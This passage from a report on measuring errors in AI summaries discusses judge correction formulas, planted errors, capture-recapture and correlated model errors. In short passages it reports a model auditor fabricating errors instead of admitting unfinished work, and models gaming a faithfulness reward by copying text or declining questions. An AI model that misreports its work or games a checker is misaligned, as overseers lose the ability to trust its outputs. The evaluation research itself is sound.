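The error rate in the emergency summaries also depends heavily on whether it is measured per check or per summary. Checking ten aspects of 100 summaries for three types of error requires 3,000 checks. The paper's categories for GPT-4 contain 122 errors, or 4% of checks, but 67% of the summaries contained at least one error. If errors were independent, the expected share would be 71%, so the errors were spread fairly evenly across the summaries.

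Comparing studies without checking the unit can therefore be misleading. Kahl and colleagues cite the 47% omission rate alongside a 3.45% rate from a study of 450 clinical notes, but do not give the unit of the second figure. If it were a rate per sentence and the omissions were independent, about half of all 20-sentence documents would have at least one omission, so the two studies' results could be nearly the same.

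### Severity and the human baseline

Most errors in the emergency summaries were minor. A senior physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more. The worst, at 6, described a patient with a migraine as having vertigo that was probably due to a stroke. GPT-4 had filled a gap left by the privacy process, so this error might not have occurred with the full note. The other two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

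The average is a poor measure of safety because many harmless errors can outweigh a few dangerous ones. Only one physician gave the scores, so the study can't show whether others would have agreed. A single change of severity could also lead a doctor to delay treatment. In the Epic test, a specialist's note described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe", but the summary called it "moderate".

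An error rate for AI summaries also does not show whether people would do better. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* had clinicians rate summaries of simulated patient records without knowing who had written them. They slightly preferred the clinicians' summaries overall, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10, but accuracy was similar, and GPT-4's summaries were less likely to omit important information. This doesn't make a 47% omission rate acceptable, and simulated records may be tidier than real ones. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know how often its doctors' summaries have the same faults.

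### Errors that readers overlook

Quality checks often remove false alarms without finding missed errors. In the news audit, teams at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue the journalists had flagged, to confirm the evidence and the classification. If a journalist overlooked an invented quotation and flagged nothing else in the answer, this review would not catch it. Reviewing a random sample of answers rated faultless would have given some idea of how many errors the journalists missed.

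Missed errors are a greater concern in the Epic test. The physicians wrote no comment on 61 of the 208 summaries, but this does not show that those summaries were correct. Ratings alone are even less informative, since physicians sometimes rated a summary positively and then described a problem in the comment.

Having two readers helps, but the emergency summaries show how much each can miss. The readers initially agreed about omissions in 91.9% of cases. Only about 6% of the aspects checked in GPT-4's summaries had an omission in the final count, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only around 0.3. The readers disagreed in about 8% of cases, more than the share that turned out to contain an omission. Discussion could settle those disagreements, but omissions that neither reader noticed would remain uncounted.

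## Estimating the distortion that the tests miss

Testers can sometimes estimate how many errors all their checkers missed. These estimates rest on assumptions about how checkers fail, and AI checkers often violate those assumptions.

### Correcting a reported rate

If a judge flags 5% of summaries, the share with a distortion may be higher or lower than 5%, because some flags are false alarms and some distorted summaries pass. Sensitivity is the share of distorted outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of accurate outputs that it passes. Together they determine the flagged rate:

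flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge that flags 5% of summaries has a sensitivity of 60%. The true rate is 6.8% if its specificity is 99%, and 3.5% if its specificity is 97%. At 95%, the true rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

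*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected error rates are too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when 7% of summaries are distorted. If 20% were distorted, this judge would flag only 14.4%.

When errors are rare, the correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. Its classifier got three of 94 labeled pairs wrong, which gave a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. In the example above, that range would allow any true rate from zero to 6.8%. Even if people labeled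 1,100 accurate outputs, the specificity would be uncertain by about one percentage point either way, and the true rate could be anything from 1.8% to 5.2%.

It may be better to use the human labels alone. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, adding a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than the same number of randomly sampled human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. On votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), human labels alone gave more precise estimates than the corrected results of any of the seven judges tested.

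A flagged rate of zero may be impossible to correct, because a judge that cannot detect a certain kind of error will report zero however common that error is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for a deployed transaction agent recognized about a fifth of the known error patterns and flagged nothing in one batch of conversations.

### Planted errors

Testers can measure a checker's sensitivity by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, changed "performs comparably to prior methods" in a manuscript to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Testers can then use the catch rate to help estimate the number of natural errors. If a checker catches 40 of 50 planted errors and also finds 20 natural ones, the text probably had about 25 natural errors, provided that both kinds are equally easy to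 find.

A checker's sensitivity can depend on the test conditions, such as how many documents it checks at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the planted errors when it checked one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. In the large batches, it invented errors instead of reporting that it had not finished, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents. A sensitivity measured on single documents would have been far too high for the large batches.

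Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had an LLM insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy. The best AI reviewing system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. It found only 26% of the real errors in papers that their authors had withdrawn, or 16% if its criticism had to match the stated reason for withdrawal exactly.

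Some planted errors were conspicuous. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample did not fit coherently with the sentences around them. However, the difference in subject could explain part of the gap, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers.

Detectors can catch artificial errors without checking any facts. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that a simple comparison of wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, the test set whose false summaries ChatGPT wrote. In the paper's own tests, detectors that relied on clues in the wording fell to near chance once those clues were gone.

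A test on planted errors can give the wrong error rate even when those errors are no easier to detect than real ones. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) planted unsupported claims in human-written peer reviews and trained a detector to find them. On planted errors from a conference not seen in training, the detector's sensitivity was 85%, and its overall accuracy implies a specificity of about 87%. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews from the same conference and found unsupported claims in 20 (1.7%).

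The detector caught all 20 but also flagged 252 of the other reviews, so only one flag in 14 was correct. In total, it flagged 23% of the reviews. Correcting this rate with the sensitivity and specificity from the planted-error test gives about 14%, more than eight times the rate the experts found. The corrected estimate is too high mainly because the detector's specificity fell to 78% on the real reviews. The accurate reviews in the planted-error test were probably easier to judge, because the researchers chose ones that agreed with the conference's final assessment of the paper.

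Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on the real reviews. It flagged 20, 17 of them correctly. Its flagged rate equaled the experts' rate only because its three false alarms offset its three misses.

A compromise is to create conditions in which an AI system tends to make its own errors. Belikova and Rykov classify the resulting test sets as semi-natural. The errors should look more like those in ordinary outputs, but someone still has to find and label them.

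### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undetected errors from the overlap between the errors that two checkers find. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. The method works for any search by two or more people, and software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

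Suppose two people independently check the same set of AI summaries. Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, with 18 in common. Ben therefore found 60% of Anna's errors. If he found 60% of all errors, his 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40:

total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain unseen. The Chapman estimate, a version for small samples, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives a total of 39.8 here.

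False alarms make the estimate too high. They add to one checker's count but rarely to the overlap, a problem that *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares to misidentifying animals in wildlife surveys. If six of Anna's 30 errors were false alarms, the estimate should have been 24 × 24 / 18, or 32. The checkers should therefore confirm each error before calculating the total.

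Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the summaries also contain 20 omissions, and neither Anna nor Ben looked for missing facts. Their counts don't change, so the estimate is still 40, but the summaries contain 60 errors, and Anna and Ben both missed 24 of them.

The estimate can also be too low when some errors are harder to spot than others, even if both checkers can find every kind. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors, of which each checker finds 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%. Each checker finds 50 errors, about 41 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then 61 errors, although there are 100. Unless false alarms are common, it is safest to treat a capture-recapture result as a minimum.

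### Models that make the same mistakes

Using two LLMs as the checkers would make capture-recapture very cheap, but LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 LLMs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

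A majority vote among models doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

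*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a task closer to checking summaries. Nine LLMs from seven model families judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

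These figures probably exaggerate the problem for clear factual errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

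shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, slightly above the paper's average, this rises to 8.8%.

This correlation would make a capture-recapture estimate of the unseen errors much too low. In a text with 100 errors, each checker would find 80, with about 69 in common, so together they would find about 91. The estimated total would be 93, which implies about two unseen errors, when there would really be about nine.

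Choosing checkers from different model families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes that used each model's internal activations to predict whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared misses came from the p₁p₂ term, which depends only on how accurate each checker is. A more accurate second checker may therefore be more useful than one from a different family.

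Testers don't need human labels to prove that two models share some errors. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Refunds end in June" and "Refunds do not end in June". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test doesn't detect the error, so the number of proven errors is a minimum for the number of shared errors.

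### Judges that favor related models

LLM judges may also prefer text from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts. Every judge judged every pair of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. No judge rated its own answers.

The researchers compared how much support each family's answers received from that family's own judge and from the other three judges. In all four families, the family's own judge gave more support, by 3.4–8.4 percentage points. Comparing different families' answers under a single judge would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen's judge seemed to have a bias of 16 points and Yi's almost none, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

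The preference did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human ratings of a subset of the answers. It may come partly from familiarity. Text from the judges' own family was more predictable to them, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. The prompts were general requests, so the preference could be larger or smaller for faithfulness judgments.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

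A judge model can favor a related model even without preferring its style, because if both models treat the same false statement as true, the judge will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

These results are a reason not to use one model family to both write and check a text. If a model changes "may cause dizziness" to "causes dizziness" because it treats the two as equivalent, a related checker may well miss the change for the same reason. This can bias comparisons between systems as well as estimates of total distortion. Suppose two systems each distort 10% of their summaries, and a judge with a specificity of 97% catches 60% of one system's distortions but only 45% of those from a system in its own family. The judge would flag 8.7% of the first system's summaries and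 7.2% of the second's, although the two are equally faithful. Testers can avoid this by having people label some outputs from each system and calculating the judge's sensitivity for each.

### Training and selecting for a high score

A faithfulness score becomes less reliable once developers use it to choose outputs. Suppose 10% of a system's summaries are distorted, and a product shows users only the summaries that pass a judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. About 4.4% of the summaries that users see would still be distorted. If the developers then ran the same judge on these summaries, it would flag none of them, because it had already passed them all, including the distorted ones.

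Training on the score can have a larger effect because it changes how the system writes. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained LLMs to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences in an answer that a version of MiniCheck classified as supported by the passages. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appeared in the responses.

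| Training | Faithfulness score | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

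Training with the faithfulness reward alone brought the score close to its maximum but made the answers much less useful. Copying raises the score because copied sentences almost always have support. Before training, the checker rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones.

The penalties mostly replaced one problem with another. When penalized for copying, the model declined most questions and wrote more sentences that only restated the question, such as "The song was released" when asked about a song. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found a similar problem when it used Vectara's HHEM detector to reward faithful reasoning. The model wrote correct steps that added no information, so the researchers added a penalty for such steps.

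Pham and colleagues avoided these problems by also rewarding content. Their method gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something beyond the question, and the passages support it. It scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method typically reduced the unsupported share of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators checked one model's answers and also found fewer unsupported sentences after training (24.8% against 33.2%).

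The new method raised coverage of the reference answers slightly, from 45.0% before training to 46.8%. Training with the penalty for moving away from the original model lowered coverage to 42.0% but produced a higher average faithfulness score than the new method, 92.7% against 90.6%. A developer who looked only at the faithfulness score would have chosen the less informative system.

Other methods reward coverage directly. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's past work. Another model reconstructs hidden parts of the original record from the summary, and an LLM judge scores the reconstruction on precision and on how much it recovers. A length penalty discourages the summarizer from keeping everything. A system trained only on coverage can earn a high score by adding low-quality material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this by using a weighted harmonic mean of precision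 and coverage as the reward, so a system cannot score well by sacrificing either one.
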